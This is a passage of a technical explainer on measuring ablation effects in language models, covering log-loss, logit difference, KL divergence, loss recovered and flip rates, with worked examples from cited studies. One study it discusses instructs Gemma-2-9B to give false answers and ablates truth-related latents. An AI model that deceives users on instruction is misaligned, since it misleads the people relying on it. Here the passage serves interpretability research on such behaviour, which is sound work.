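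Special tokens also distort such figures, because the start token's activation is so large and so unlike the others that it can dominate an average. One of Google's released dictionaries explained 86.3% of the variance in the model's activations when Noël excluded the first position. With that position included, explained variance fell to −3.5, far worse than always guessing the average activation. Noël writes that the handling of special tokens can also reverse a comparison of causal effects, but demonstrates a reversal only from correcting for size. The evidence on special tokens is limited to how well a dictionary rebuilds activations, but that is reason enough to exclude them before pooling and to report the exclusion.

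## What does a rise in log-loss show?

A rise in log-loss shows that the ablated model gives a lower probability than the intact model to the tokens that actually come next. On a single token, the rise depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities:

Δloss = ln(p intact / p ablated)

A rise in log-loss depends on the ratio between the old and new probabilities. In the John and Mary example, the probability of "Mary" fell from 0.60 to 0.45, a rise of 0.29 nats. A token whose probability fell from 0.0060 to 0.0045 would show the same rise, although it lost only 0.15 percentage points instead of 15. A rise of 0.69 nats means the probability halved, and 2.30 nats means it fell to a tenth. For small rises, the number of nats roughly equals the relative fall in probability, so 0.05 nats is a fall of about 5%.

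Researchers average the rises over many tokens. Some report the result as perplexity, the exponential of the mean log-loss. A mean loss of 3.00 nats gives a perplexity of 20.1, about as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. A rise of 0.05 nats always multiplies perplexity by 1.05, but this adds 1 point at a starting loss of 3 nats and 21 points at 6, so differences in perplexity points are not comparable between models.

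### Log-loss and logits

The log-probability of a token is its logit minus a normaliser, ln Σ exp(logit j), which depends on the logits of the whole vocabulary. The change in log-loss therefore has two parts:

Δloss = fall in the correct token's logit − fall in the normaliser

Some studies report only the fall in the correct token's logit (the target logit). Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 1 to every logit raises the target logit by 1 but leaves the model's output probabilities unchanged. A fall in the target logit therefore indicates damage only if the competing logits fall by less.

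*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) notes that the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" equals the log-odds between the two names, because the normaliser cancels in the subtraction. Zhang and Nanda prefer this measure for the name task because it is unaffected by a head that raises the logits of all names equally. Ablating such a head would raise the log-loss on "Mary", since the head makes every name more likely.

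The logit difference also stays sensitive when the model is very confident. Suppose that only the two names have appreciable probability, and that a head adds 3 to the logit difference. If removing the head lowers the difference from 8 to 5, log-loss rises by only 0.006 nats, because "Mary" keeps a probability above 99%. If removing it lowers the difference from 1 to −2, log-loss rises by 1.81 nats, even though the head's effect on the logit difference is the same.

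Raw probability has a similar problem near zero. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the names in the prompt with three unrelated ones, GPT-2 small gave the original answer a probability of 0.0005. They then restored the clean outputs of two heads known to work against the right answer. Neither head's effect was visible in the probability, which had almost no room to fall, but both were visible in the logit difference.

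A logit difference can improve merely because a patch damages the model. In a denoising experiment, the model starts out giving the wrong name the higher logit. A patch that flattens the model's predictions will lower that logit, which looks like a partial recovery of the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two answers separately. The measure also needs a meaningful wrong answer to compare with the right one, which ordinary text rarely provides, so studies on natural text mostly use log-loss or KL divergence.

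### Changed predictions and worse predictions

KL divergence compares the two models' predictions over the whole vocabulary:

KL = Σ p intact(i) × ln(p intact(i) / p ablated(i))

The rise in log-loss (Δloss) is the logarithm of the intact model's probability divided by the ablated model's probability, taken for the token that occurred. KL divergence averages the same logarithm over all tokens, weighted by the intact model's probabilities. It is therefore the expected rise in log-loss on text generated by the intact model. Real text comes from other sources, so the two measures can differ widely.

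Suppose that at every position the intact model gives one token a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2, and that an ablation changes both to 0.5. Log-loss rises by 0.470 nats wherever the more probable token occurs and falls by 0.916 nats wherever the other occurs. The average change therefore depends on how often the more probable token occurs.

| Favoured token occurs | Mean change in log-loss | KL divergence |
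|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | +0.193 | 0.193 |
| 66% of the time | −0.001 | 0.193 |
| 50% of the time | −0.223 | 0.193 |

In the first row, the model's confidence is justified, and the two measures agree. In the second row, the model is overconfident, and the gains and losses cancel almost exactly, even though the ablation changed every prediction. In the last row, the ablation improves the model. Gains and losses cannot cancel in KL divergence because it is never negative.

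A near-zero change in mean log-loss is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use a component. KL divergence is a better measure of whether it does, but it doesn't show whether the component helps or harms. Heimersheim and Nanda add that KL divergence also reflects changes unrelated to the behaviour under study.

An ablation study can use both KL divergence and log-loss. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) ablated single weights in small transformers. It used KL divergence to find the tokens where removing a weight changed the predictions most, and log-loss to measure how much the weight helped prediction at those tokens.

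### When log-loss and the target logit disagree

*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) gives an example of how far two measures can diverge for a single ablation. Xu looked for groups of attention heads that tend to focus on the same inputs, zeroed each group, and compared the damage with that from zeroing five random sets of the same size. The tests on natural text used 2,000 passages, with one predicted token in each, and two open models, Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B.

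Each z-score below is the group's effect minus the average effect of the five random sets, divided by the standard deviation of those five effects. The last row follows from the identity for Δloss above.

| | Pythia 1B, 9 heads | OLMo 1B, 10 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Change in log-loss | +0.050 | +1.435 |
| Same, random sets (mean ± SD) | −0.236 ± 0.146 | −0.121 ± 0.043 |
| z-score, log-loss | +1.95 | +36.4 |
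| Change in target logit | −3.00 | −4.88 |
| z-score, target logit | −52.5 | −50.9 |
| Accuracy, before and after | 27.9%, 21.1% | 27.8%, 10.4% |
| Implied fall in the normaliser | 2.95 | 3.44 |

The Pythia result is borderline when measured by log-loss but has the largest z-score in the study when measured by target logit. Xu's explanation is that the heads matter for predicting the right token, but later layers partly reconstruct their output, which limits the rise in log-loss.

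Most of the gap probably has a simpler explanation. Xu describes the fall of 3.00 as a fall in the correct token's log-probability, but log-loss is the negative of log-probability, so the mean log-probability fell by only 0.050. The 3.00 must be the fall in the correct token's logit. The normaliser fell by 2.95, so the competing logits dropped by nearly as much as the correct one. A shift shared by all the logits doesn't change the output, so no later layer has to repair it.

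Pythia's accuracy fell by almost 7 points, so its predictions did change. The most likely reason that log-loss did not show this is that rises on some tokens cancelled falls on others. The intact model had a mean loss of nearly 6 nats on these tokens while getting 28% of them right, which suggests many confident mistakes. An ablation that flattens such a model's predictions raises the loss on tokens it had right and lowers it on those it had badly wrong. This would also explain why the random ablations lowered the loss. KL divergence, or the spread of the changes over single tokens, would help to test this explanation, but Xu measured only log-loss, accuracy and target logit.

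The z-scores differ partly because the random sets vary by different amounts. For log-loss, OLMo's z-score is 19 times Pythia's. Measured from the average of the random sets, the effects are 1.556 nats for OLMo and 0.286 for Pythia, a factor of 5.4. The other factor of 3.4 arises because OLMo's random sets happened to vary less. Pythia's z-scores for the target logit and log-loss differ for the same two reasons. If the random sets left the target logit unchanged on average, the effect on the logit is about 10 times the effect on log-loss, and the remaining factor of 2.5 arises because the random sets varied less in their effect on the logit.

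Xu makes the same point about OLMo, where the effect of 1.435 nats is smaller than the 1.853 nats in a test on artificial sequences. That test had a z-score of only 1.83, because its random sets had a standard deviation of 0.69. Five controls are also too few to estimate a standard deviation well. If the control effects follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, so a reported z-score of 36 is compatible with anything from about 13 to 61. To interpret such scores, a reader needs the effects in nats for the group and for each control.

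Xu recommends the target logit as the main indicator and log-loss as a conservative minimum, but calls this an observation that needs further study. Two of Xu's other tests count against the recommendation. In Pythia on artificial sequences, the target logit fell by only 0.64 while log-loss rose by 2.69 nats, because the competing logits went up. In OLMoE, a model that sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, zeroing 22 heads lowered the target logit by 1.52 on one group of passages while log-loss improved by 0.65 nats. Xu considers both changes to be in the wrong direction for a real circuit, although a falling target logit counts as damage under the study's own criteria. Log-loss and accuracy at least describe the model's predictions, which the raw target logit does not.

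### Effects on rare tokens

Averaging also hides effects that are large but rare. Suppose a component matters for only 1% of tokens, and removing it raises log-loss on those tokens by 0.4 nats, which cuts their probability by a third. The average rise across all tokens is 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004 nats, the same as if removing a component raised log-loss by 0.004 nats on every token. If the first component slightly harms predictions on the other 99% of tokens, so that removing it lowers log-loss there by 0.002 nats, the average rise drops to about 0.002 nats.

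The remedy is to divide the tokens into classes and report each class's share of the text along with the mean effect within it. The overall effect is the sum of the products:

mean effect = Σ (share of class c) × (mean effect in class c)

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim zeroed one weight in a weight-sparse transformer that writes Python code. Training forces nearly all of the weights in such a model to zero. The model's mean log-loss changed by only 0.00042 nats. Restoring the weight only at the tokens "import" and "from" repaired all of the damage, while restoring it at every other token repaired none.

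Choosing the class after seeing the effects creates the opposite error. With enough possible classes, one will have a large average effect by chance. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's method chooses classes this way, so they measured how much it matters. For each weight, a language model read the passages where the ablation had changed predictions most and wrote up to 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters. The best rule passed if restoring the weight where the rule held repaired at least 75% of the damage, restoring it elsewhere repaired at most 25%, and the rule covered no more than half the tokens. They then tested the same rule on fresh text, first on one sample and then on ten.

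| Model | Passed on the text used to write the rule | Passed on one fresh sample | Passed reliably over ten fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, short stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, short stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

In Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model, 12% of the sampled weights seemed to have a well-defined class of tokens, but almost none of these classes were confirmed. The sparse models lost a smaller share of theirs. The test in the last column is also stricter, because a weight has to pass clearly on average, so some of the drop may come from real effects that were too noisy to confirm.

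Experimenters can avoid the problem by defining classes in advance from the text alone, for instance by part of speech or word frequency, or by choosing them on a discovery set and measuring on a held-out one. Classes based on the intact model's success need particular care, because an experimenter who keeps only the correctly predicted tokens will find a rise in log-loss from almost any ablation that flattens the predictions. In the example with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the tokens that the intact model ranked first always show a rise of 0.470 nats, even when the average over all tokens is zero or negative. Running the control ablations on the same class shows how much of the rise comes from this selection.

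### Loss recovered

The share of damage repaired is an example of a "loss recovered" score, which researchers also use to judge sparse autoencoders. They replace the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them and ask how much of the harm from zeroing the activations the reconstruction avoids:

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − intact loss)

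*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains that, on this measure, an autoencoder that always outputs zeros scores 0% and a perfect one scores 100%. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) computes the measure on 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens that were not used to train the autoencoder.

The score depends heavily on its denominator, the rise in loss under zero ablation. Zeroing the whole residual stream at some layer raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Suppose the loss is 3.00 nats for the intact model, 12.00 with zeros and 3.18 with the reconstruction. The score is 98%, but perplexity has risen by 20%. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) makes this objection and gives the score of its own autoencoder with 16 million latents, 98.2%, only for completeness. It proposes measuring the remaining damage by the computing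 power needed to train a language model with the same loss as the one running on reconstructions, which doesn't depend on zero ablation.

When the denominator is very small, the score becomes unstable. In the single-weight experiments it is the effect of one weight on the mean log-loss:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored under the rule − intact loss) / (loss with the weight zeroed everywhere − intact loss)

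An error of 0.000001 nats in the numerator changes the recovery by a tenth of a percentage point if zeroing the weight raises the log-loss by 0.001 nats, but by 100 points if zeroing it raises the log-loss by only 0.000001 nats. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim put the noise floor of their measurements at about 0.000001 nats, and warn that a weight with such a small effect can match a rule by accident. They treat recoveries above 100% on such weights as numerically unreliable.

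A recovery above 100% can also be real, because larger effects may partly cancel to give a small average. Suppose that a weight lowers the mean loss by 0.003 nats through its effect on some tokens and raises it by 0.002 through its effect on others. Zeroing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.001 nats. Restoring it only where it helps brings the loss 0.002 nats below that of the intact model, a recovery of 300%. Restoring it only where it harms gives −200%. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found negative values of this kind in the sparse models and took them as evidence of a real, localised effect. Readers cannot tell such a case from noise by the ratio alone, so a report should give the numerator and denominator in nats, with the uncertainty of each.

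### Passages in the prompt

The same measure can attribute an answer to parts of the prompt. Many systems retrieve passages from a database and give them to a language model along with the user's question. To find out which passages an answer depended on, an experimenter can delete one at a time and measure the fall in the log-likelihood of the original answer. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the leave-one-out score of passage i as

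score i = ln p(answer | question, all passages) − ln p(answer | question, all passages except i)

The experimenter feeds the model its old answer instead of having it write a new one, and adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens, so the score is the total rise in log-loss over the answer. This requires the probabilities of a fixed text, which commercial services often don't provide, as *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) notes.

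Scoring every passage takes one run of the model with all the passages and another run with each passage deleted, which requires a lot of computation for large models and long prompts. Liu and colleagues reduced this by reusing computations for the text before the deleted passage, testing whole paragraphs before their sentences, and substituting a smaller model from the same family. On a question-answering dataset, the scores from Llama models with 8 billion and 1 billion parameters had correlations of 0.94 and 0.88 with those from a 70-billion-parameter model. Combining the methods made the calculation over 300 times faster but somewhat less accurate.

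Log-loss summed over an answer grows with the answer's length, so *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) divides by the number of tokens. But if the passage supplied only a date, averaging again dilutes the effect, because it includes all the words that the model could have predicted without the passage.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested several scores against a direct check of where a claim came from. They changed a fact, such as a year, in all the retrieved passages and asked the question again. A model that reported the new value had used the passages, and one that repeated the old value had relied on memory. They then measured how often each score correctly ordered a pair of claims, one from the passages and one from memory, where guessing gives 0.50. A score that compared the model's predictions at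 the disputed token with and without the passages averaged 0.79 over six models. Similar comparisons over the whole sentence gave 0.67 to 0.70.

Leave-one-out scores did worse, at 0.54 to 0.67 depending on the model. A small score can mean that the model ignored the passage, that it read the passage but also knew the fact, or that another passage contained the same fact. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) converts the scores into labels by dividing each positive score by their sum, and attributes passages with a below-average share to the model's own knowledge. If two passages state the same fact, deleting either one may change nothing, and the rule would then attribute the fact to the model's own knowledge even though the model had read it. Like loss recovered, the shares also mean little when the divisor is close to zero.

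Duplicate evidence is common enough to affect ablation results. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) studied questions about long documents in which the required fact appears more than once. In 41% to 56% of these cases, masking only the region labelled as correct made it look unnecessary, although masking every copy changed the answer.

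## What does a flip rate show, and when does it disagree with log-loss?

A flip rate is the share of examples on which a model's chosen token or answer changes after an ablation. Log-loss registers every shift in the probability of the right token, while a flip rate registers a shift only if it changes the model's output. The simplest case is a single next token under greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable token:

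flip rate = (examples whose top token differs between the intact and ablated runs) / (all examples)

For longer answers, experimenters usually compare only the part that matters, such as the final number in a calculation, because one changed word near the start can change all the wording after it. Many models also choose tokens at random, weighted by probability, so the same prompt can produce different answers even without ablation. In that case, experimenters compare each answer from the ablated model with a reference, usually the intact model's most common answer, and report the share that differ.

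### Changed answers and lost answers

A flip rate counts changes of any kind. A fall in accuracy is a net figure, in which flips from wrong to right cancel flips from right to wrong:

flip rate = (right answers lost + right answers gained + one wrong answer swapped for another) / (all examples)

change in accuracy = (right answers gained − right answers lost) / (all examples)

If an ablation turns 10 of 100 answers from right to wrong and another 10 from wrong to right, the flip rate is at least 20% but accuracy does not change.

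In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to give incorrect True or False answers to factual statements. They then ablated 16 sparse autoencoder latents that aligned with a direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones, and to which the model's answer was sensitive. Of 800 answers, 86 changed from True to False and 4 from False to True, a flip rate of 11.3%. Accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%, a net loss of 58 right answers. With only two possible answers, every flip either loses a right answer or gains one, so the model must have lost 74 and gained 16.

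The ratio of 86 to 4 is good evidence that these latents push the model towards "True". Accuracy fell, which rules out that the ablation stopped the model from lying, though the flip rate alone might have suggested it. Among the 70 negated translations, one of the twelve categories of statement, 4 answers changed to False and 5 to True, so 13% of answers flipped with almost no net shift in either direction.

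A flip rate also needs a check that the output still makes sense, because an ablation that made a model produce gibberish would change every answer. Tiwari and colleagues recorded the share of outputs that were still "True" or "False", and it stayed at 100%.

### Why flips depend on the starting margin

Suppose the intact model gives the right token a probability of 0.60 and its closest rival 0.30 on one prompt, and gives them 0.41 and 0.40 on another. The margin on each prompt is the difference between the two tokens' logits, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

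| | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Right token and rival, intact | 0.60, 0.30 | 0.41, 0.40 |
| Right token and rival, ablated | 0.46, 0.44 | 0.40, 0.41 |
| Rise in log-loss | 0.27 nats | 0.02 nats |
| Margin, before and after | 0.69, 0.04 | 0.02, −0.02 |
| Does the top token change? | No | Yes |

The ablation costs about eleven times as much log-loss on the first prompt as on the second, and moves the margin thirteen times as far, yet only the second prompt flips. The reason is that a flip occurs exactly when the margin falls by more than its starting value:

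flip on example x if fall in margin(x) > starting margin(x)

The flip rate is the share of examples whose starting margin was smaller than the amount the ablation took off it. If an ablation lowers every margin by 1, and the prompts have margins spread evenly between 0 and 4, a quarter of them flip. On prompts with margins between 2 and 6, the same ablation flips none. Two experimenters could therefore report flip rates of 25% and 0% for the same head, with the same effect on the margin, because one of them wrote easier prompts. Comparisons between models have the same problem, because a model with larger starting margins will show fewer flips for the same reduction.

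An ablation can also cause flips without shifting the margins in a consistent direction. If it instead raises half of the margins by 1 and lowers the other half by 1, an eighth of the first set of prompts flips, although the average margin does not change. Any disturbance of the model should therefore cause some flips, and measuring how many requires a matched control.

A token with a probability above one half stays in first place until it falls to one half or below, so a flip away from a right answer that had a probability of 0.99 raises log-loss by at least ln(0.99/0.50), or 0.68 nats. But log-loss can rise by much more than this without a flip. If the right token drops from 0.60 to 0.05, log-loss rises by 2.48 nats, yet the token can remain in first place if the lost probability is spread thinly enough over the rest of the vocabulary. Flips can also occur without any change in log-loss,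 because when the two most probable tokens are both wrong, they can swap places without affecting the probability of the right one.

Tiwari and colleagues found that flip rates varied widely between kinds of statement. Ablating the same 16 latents flipped 24% of answers about Spanish–English translations and 19% of those about inventors, but none of the 70 about animal classes. They suggest that the margins on the animal statements were too large for a small ablation to overturn. That is plausible, but the flip rate alone cannot distinguish this explanation from the latents having no effect on those statements.

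The remedy is to record the margin as well. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) uses the margin as its main measure of damage because it shows both how far the prediction moved and whether it flipped, which happens when the margin reaches zero. The margin is also unaffected by shifts shared by all the logits, which an ablation can cause by shrinking the residual stream before the model's final normalisation step. In the models Oskin tested, the raw logit and the margin disagreed in up to 45% of cases about whether an ablation had done harm.

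### Floors and ceilings

Accuracy cannot fall below zero, so a model that rarely gets a task right has little accuracy to lose. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested GPT-2 small on name prompts like the one about John and Mary and found the right name on top for only 13% of them. Destroying the model completely would cost 13 points there, and removing one useful head might cost one or two. (The figure is surprisingly low for the model in which researchers have studied this task most closely, and may reflect the particular prompts.)

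When accuracy is low, an ablation can also raise it for reasons that have little to do with the behaviour under study. OLMoE, one of the larger models in the comparison, ranked the right name first on 58.6% of prompts, but ranked it above the wrong name on 99.6%. When the right name was not first, the top token was mostly a function word or a punctuation mark. Ablating a group of heads that attend to the previous token raised accuracy by 26 points. Because the intact model already preferred the right name to the wrong one on almost every prompt, most of that gain must come from names overtaking words such as "the". Researchers studying the choice between two names should count flips between those names, and count separately how often a third token ranks first.

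Near a ceiling, accuracy changes in a few coarse steps. A model with 99.6% accuracy on 500 prompts makes two mistakes, and each further mistake lowers accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. Prompts that a model nearly always gets right also tend to have large margins, so an ablation can shrink those margins considerably before accuracy changes.

### When the margin shrinks and accuracy stays put

Xu found such cases by running the same procedure on Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, three open models that use about a billion parameters per token. The models had to complete the name prompts and sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", where any two-digit number above 41 is right. For each task, Xu picked attention heads by what they attend to, mean-ablated them, and recorded accuracy and the average difference between the logits of right and wrong answers.

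| Model and task | Heads ablated | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, names | 5 that attend to the repeated name | +0.6 | −3.00 |
| OLMo, years | 5 that attend to the starting year | −0.6 | −1.98 |
| OLMoE, years | 5 that attend to the starting year | −4.6 | −2.33 |
| OLMoE, years | 8 that attend to the previous token | −6.0 | −2.21 |

In the first row, the right name's lead over the wrong name fell from 3.95 to 0.95, while accuracy changed by only three prompts in 500. The wrong name moved much closer to the right one without overtaking it. On a prompt with exactly these leads and all the probability on the two names, log-loss would rise by about 0.31 nats. An experimenter who looked only at accuracy would have missed this effect and concluded that these heads play no part in the task.

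Xu concludes from the first two rows that accuracy is "the wrong primary metric" for ablations in these models, which is too strong as a general rule because other ablations in the same study had large effects on accuracy. Ablating five heads in Pythia, for example, lowered its accuracy on the years task by 69 points. The last two rows show that the choice of measure can matter even when both measures register an effect. By accuracy, ablating the heads that attend to the previous token does more damage, with 30 lost answers against 23, and Xu counts this among the evidence that OLMoE builds its computations on such heads. By logit difference, ablating the heads that attend to the starting year does slightly more damage. The ranking for this task is close to a tie, and Xu's argument gets more support from the two other tasks in which the gap is large.

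Stable accuracy is also weaker evidence than a stable top token. The change of +0.6 points is a net figure, so it could consist of 3 gains and no losses or of 40 gains and 37 losses. On the years task, a model that switched its answer from 45 to 52 would count as unchanged, since both are correct. A table of transitions, like the one for the True/False answers, would show both kinds of change.

An average logit difference also doesn't show how many answers an ablation changed. When Xu ablated two groups of late-layer heads together in Pythia, the right name's average logit lead over the wrong name fell from +4.00 to −0.47, but the model still put the right name first on 37.6% of prompts.

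### Sampled answers flip without any ablation

Before crediting any flips in sampled answers to an ablation, the experimenter has to measure how often two runs of the intact model disagree. If the possible answers have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, two independent runs of the intact model differ with probability

baseline flip rate = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)

In the worked example, the intact model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.60 and 0.30 on the first prompt. If a third token has the remaining 0.10, two samples from the intact model differ 54% of the time. A sample from the intact model and one from the ablated model differ 58% of the time, so the ablation accounts for only 4 percentage points of the flip rate. On the second prompt, both rates are 64%. Sampling therefore shows a small effect on the first prompt and almost no effect on the second, although greedy decoding showed a flip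 only on the second.

To measure the baseline, the experimenter runs the intact model a second time and scores the new answers as if they came from an ablated model. Subtracting the baseline from the flip rate is a reasonable first correction, but the result can be negative. An ablation that makes a model give its most common answer every time lowers the flip rate below the baseline, even though it changes the model's behaviour a great deal.

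Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, give an example of how large the baseline can be. They study whether language models can predict how edits to a prompt would change their own answers, so they first have to measure what the edits do. In one test, they asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 five times to write a function that returns the largest element of a list. Two of the five programs used an explicit loop. After an edit that asked for variables named "for_", "while_" and "range_", all five did. Zeng and colleagues compare the majority before and after the edit, so they record this change from no loop to a loop as a flip.

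The edit probably had an effect here, but the majority rule is unreliable when the model's outputs are nearly evenly split. Suppose the true chance of a loop is 40%, the rate in the five samples before the edit. Two batches of five from the same unedited prompt would then have different majorities 43% of the time. A majority rule can also miss real changes. In another test, the researchers inserted a false fact into an arithmetic problem and sampled ten answers from each model. The fact changed 9 of 10 answers from GPT-5.5 and 3 of 10 from Claude Opus 4.7. Only the GPT-5.5 result counts as a flip, although a 30% chance of repeating a planted error is worth knowing about.

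### What five samples can settle

The same benchmark uses ablation to score parts of a prompt. One prompt contains a question about how many hours two people need to finish a 360-piece puzzle and an instruction to give a smaller number than the calculation suggests. Zeng and colleagues removed one of three components at a time, drew five answers for each version, and compared them with the answers to the full prompt, which were all 1.

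| Component removed | Five answers | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the puzzle and speed of the two people | 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1/5 |
| Request for the answer in hours | 60, 60, 60, 60, 30 | 5/5 |
| Instruction to give a smaller number | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0/5 |

The request for hours has the highest flip rate, so it counts as the most influential component. Claude Opus 4.7 had predicted that the most influential component would be the instruction to give a smaller number, but the model had ignored that instruction every time.

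Five flips out of five are convincing here. Even if the intact prompt had a one-in-five chance of producing something other than 1, five such answers in a row would come up only about 3 times in 10,000. A difference between one flip and none is much weaker evidence. A component whose removal changes the answer 20% of the time will show no flips in five samples about a third of the time, and when there are no flips in five samples, the 95% confidence interval for the flip rate is 0 to 52%.

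Another item in the benchmark relies on the same kind of difference. A user claiming to be a sports journalist asked which over-the-counter substances bodybuilders abuse, and the researchers put one of three extra instructions before the question. The model refused once in five attempts when the instruction demanded a particular data format, and never when it warned about harm or malicious users. The benchmark therefore lists the format as the most influential instruction, and Zeng and colleagues explain that the model found the rigid format suspicious. But if each instruction had the same 10% chance of causing a refusal on each attempt, one of them would still produce more refusals than either of the others 55% of the time. A single refusal is too little evidence to establish that the format matters more than the warnings, or to explain why it would.

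Errors in single labels tend to average out over a whole benchmark, which is a point in the design's favour. When Zeng and colleagues varied the number of samples per prompt for one model, its overall score stayed within the margin of error. But this averaging doesn't help identify which sentence of a particular prompt was responsible for an answer.

The puzzle also shows a limit of flip rate that more samples would not remove. The answer can't be worked out without the size of the puzzle and the speed of the players, yet four of the model's five answers were still 1. The researchers attribute this to the model falling back on a small, generic number of hours, which happened to be right. Flip rate therefore makes the facts needed for the calculation look almost irrelevant. The probability of the answer "1" might have revealed that they mattered, if the model was less sure of its guess than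 of its calculation. Changing the facts so that the right answer becomes 3 would be a better test, because the default answer would then differ from the calculated one.

### When removing more brings the answer back

An answer that changes when some components are removed can change back when more are removed. Tiwari and colleagues found this when they ablated 126 latents cumulatively, starting with the most important.

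| Latents ablated | Flip rate | Average margin of True over False |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.28 |
| 96 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 126 | 0.10 | 1.87 |

Removing the last 30 latents undid two thirds of the flips. According to the researchers, these latents had pushed the answer in the opposite direction from the others, so removing them moved the margin back up. If the experiment had tested only the full set of 126, it would have reported a smaller effect than the 13% that the top 16 latents produced alone.

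The average margin was 0.10 because the model answered some statements with a confident True and others with a confident False, and their margins cancelled. The average absolute margin stayed between 1.7 and 2.8 throughout, so the model had not become undecided.

Oskin met the same problem when searching for the smallest set of components necessary for a prediction. The procedure ranks all components by their contribution to the predicted token's logit, then looks for the smallest number k such that removing the top k changes the prediction. Bisection is faster than testing every k in turn. It tests the middle of the range, then continues in the lower half if the prediction flips and in the upper half if it doesn't.

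Bisection works only if a prediction that has flipped stays flipped as more components are removed. Suppose that removing 4 components flips a prediction, removing between 5 and 9 restores it, and removing 10 or more flips it again. A search between 1 and 16 first tests 8, finds no flip and discards everything below 9. It then tests 12, 10 and 9, and returns 10 instead of 4.

To see how often this happens, Oskin tested every k on four models, two of them trained for the study.

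| Model | Predictions that flipped at some k | Stayed flipped as k grew | Bisection correct | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-style model | 25 of 39 | 72% | 84% | 4 components |
| Same, with a different activation function | 37 of 38 | 89% | 100% | 0 |
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 31 of 33 | 84% | 94% | 16 components |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 29 of 32 | 83% | 90% | 25 components |

On 11% to 28% of predictions, some larger removal restored the original answer. Oskin attributes this to the top k components also supplying inputs to lower-ranked ones, so that each removal changes what the remaining components compute, and these can make up for part of the loss (self-repair). The samples are small, and bisection went wrong on only about 9 of the 122 predictions that flipped. But an error of 25 components is serious when the sets have around a dozen members, and a table of medians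 would not show it. In the first model, the median margin fell steadily as k grew, so the reversals were visible only on individual predictions.

Oskin therefore scans upwards from one component and stops at the first flip, which gives the correct minimum for the ranking. However, 20 of the 142 predictions never flipped, and these are presumably among the most robust. The reported medians leave them out, so a figure such as "13 components" describes only predictions that flipped.

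### When the decision is what matters

The flip rate is the right primary measure when somebody will act on the answer without seeing the probabilities. For example, a content filter either blocks a message or lets it through. The flip rate is also often the only measure available for commercial models.

Automated fact-checking is a clear case. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, give a language model a claim and a set of sentences, and ask for a verdict (supported, refuted or not enough information) together with the sentences that justify it. They then delete the cited sentences and ask again, for several rounds. Here a flip is the desired outcome, because a system that relies on its evidence should switch to "not enough information" once the evidence has gone. With a₀ for the accuracy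 before any deletion and a₁ for the accuracy after the first round, they measure

immediate sensitivity = 1 − a₁ / a₀

for claims that the full text supports or refutes. A fall from 0.90 to 0.54, for instance, would give a sensitivity of 0.40. In practice, the models often kept their verdicts. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct levelled off well short of full abstention, sometimes citing an irrelevant sentence in place of the deleted one.

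Because the formula uses accuracy, a change from "supported" to "refuted" counts the same as a change to "not enough information", though the test is meant to detect only the second. A verdict may also persist legitimately, as with duplicate passages in a prompt, because the remaining text may still contain enough evidence. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that annotators in such datasets usually mark enough evidence to decide the claim, but not all of it. Counting the transitions between verdicts and checking the remaining text for evidence would address both problems.

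Even here, a continuous measure distinguishes two cases in which the flip rate is zero. If the probability of "supported" stays at 0.99 after the deletion, the model did not rely on the evidence. If it drops from 0.99 to 0.60, the model did rely on it, but its memory or the remaining text was enough to keep the verdict.

A result is more credible when the measures agree. Tiwari and colleagues compared three sets of 16 latents. Those that both aligned with the truth direction and affected the model's answer flipped 12.1% of answers, with a KL divergence of 0.11 nats. Those chosen for alignment alone flipped 6.1%, with a divergence of 0.05 nats, and random latents flipped 0.8%, with a divergence close to zero. The sets rank in the same order on both measures, so the first set's higher flip rate is unlikely to come merely from a few statements whose answers were already close to flipping.

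## How many examples does the experiment need?

The number of examples an ablation experiment needs depends on the size of the effect to be detected and on how much that effect varies between examples. Detecting a mean rise in log-loss of 0.05 nats with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats requires about 784 examples. An experiment with 100 examples would usually miss it.

Ablation is a paired comparison of two runs on each example, so the experimenter analyses only the differences in loss:

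standard error of the mean effect = s / √n

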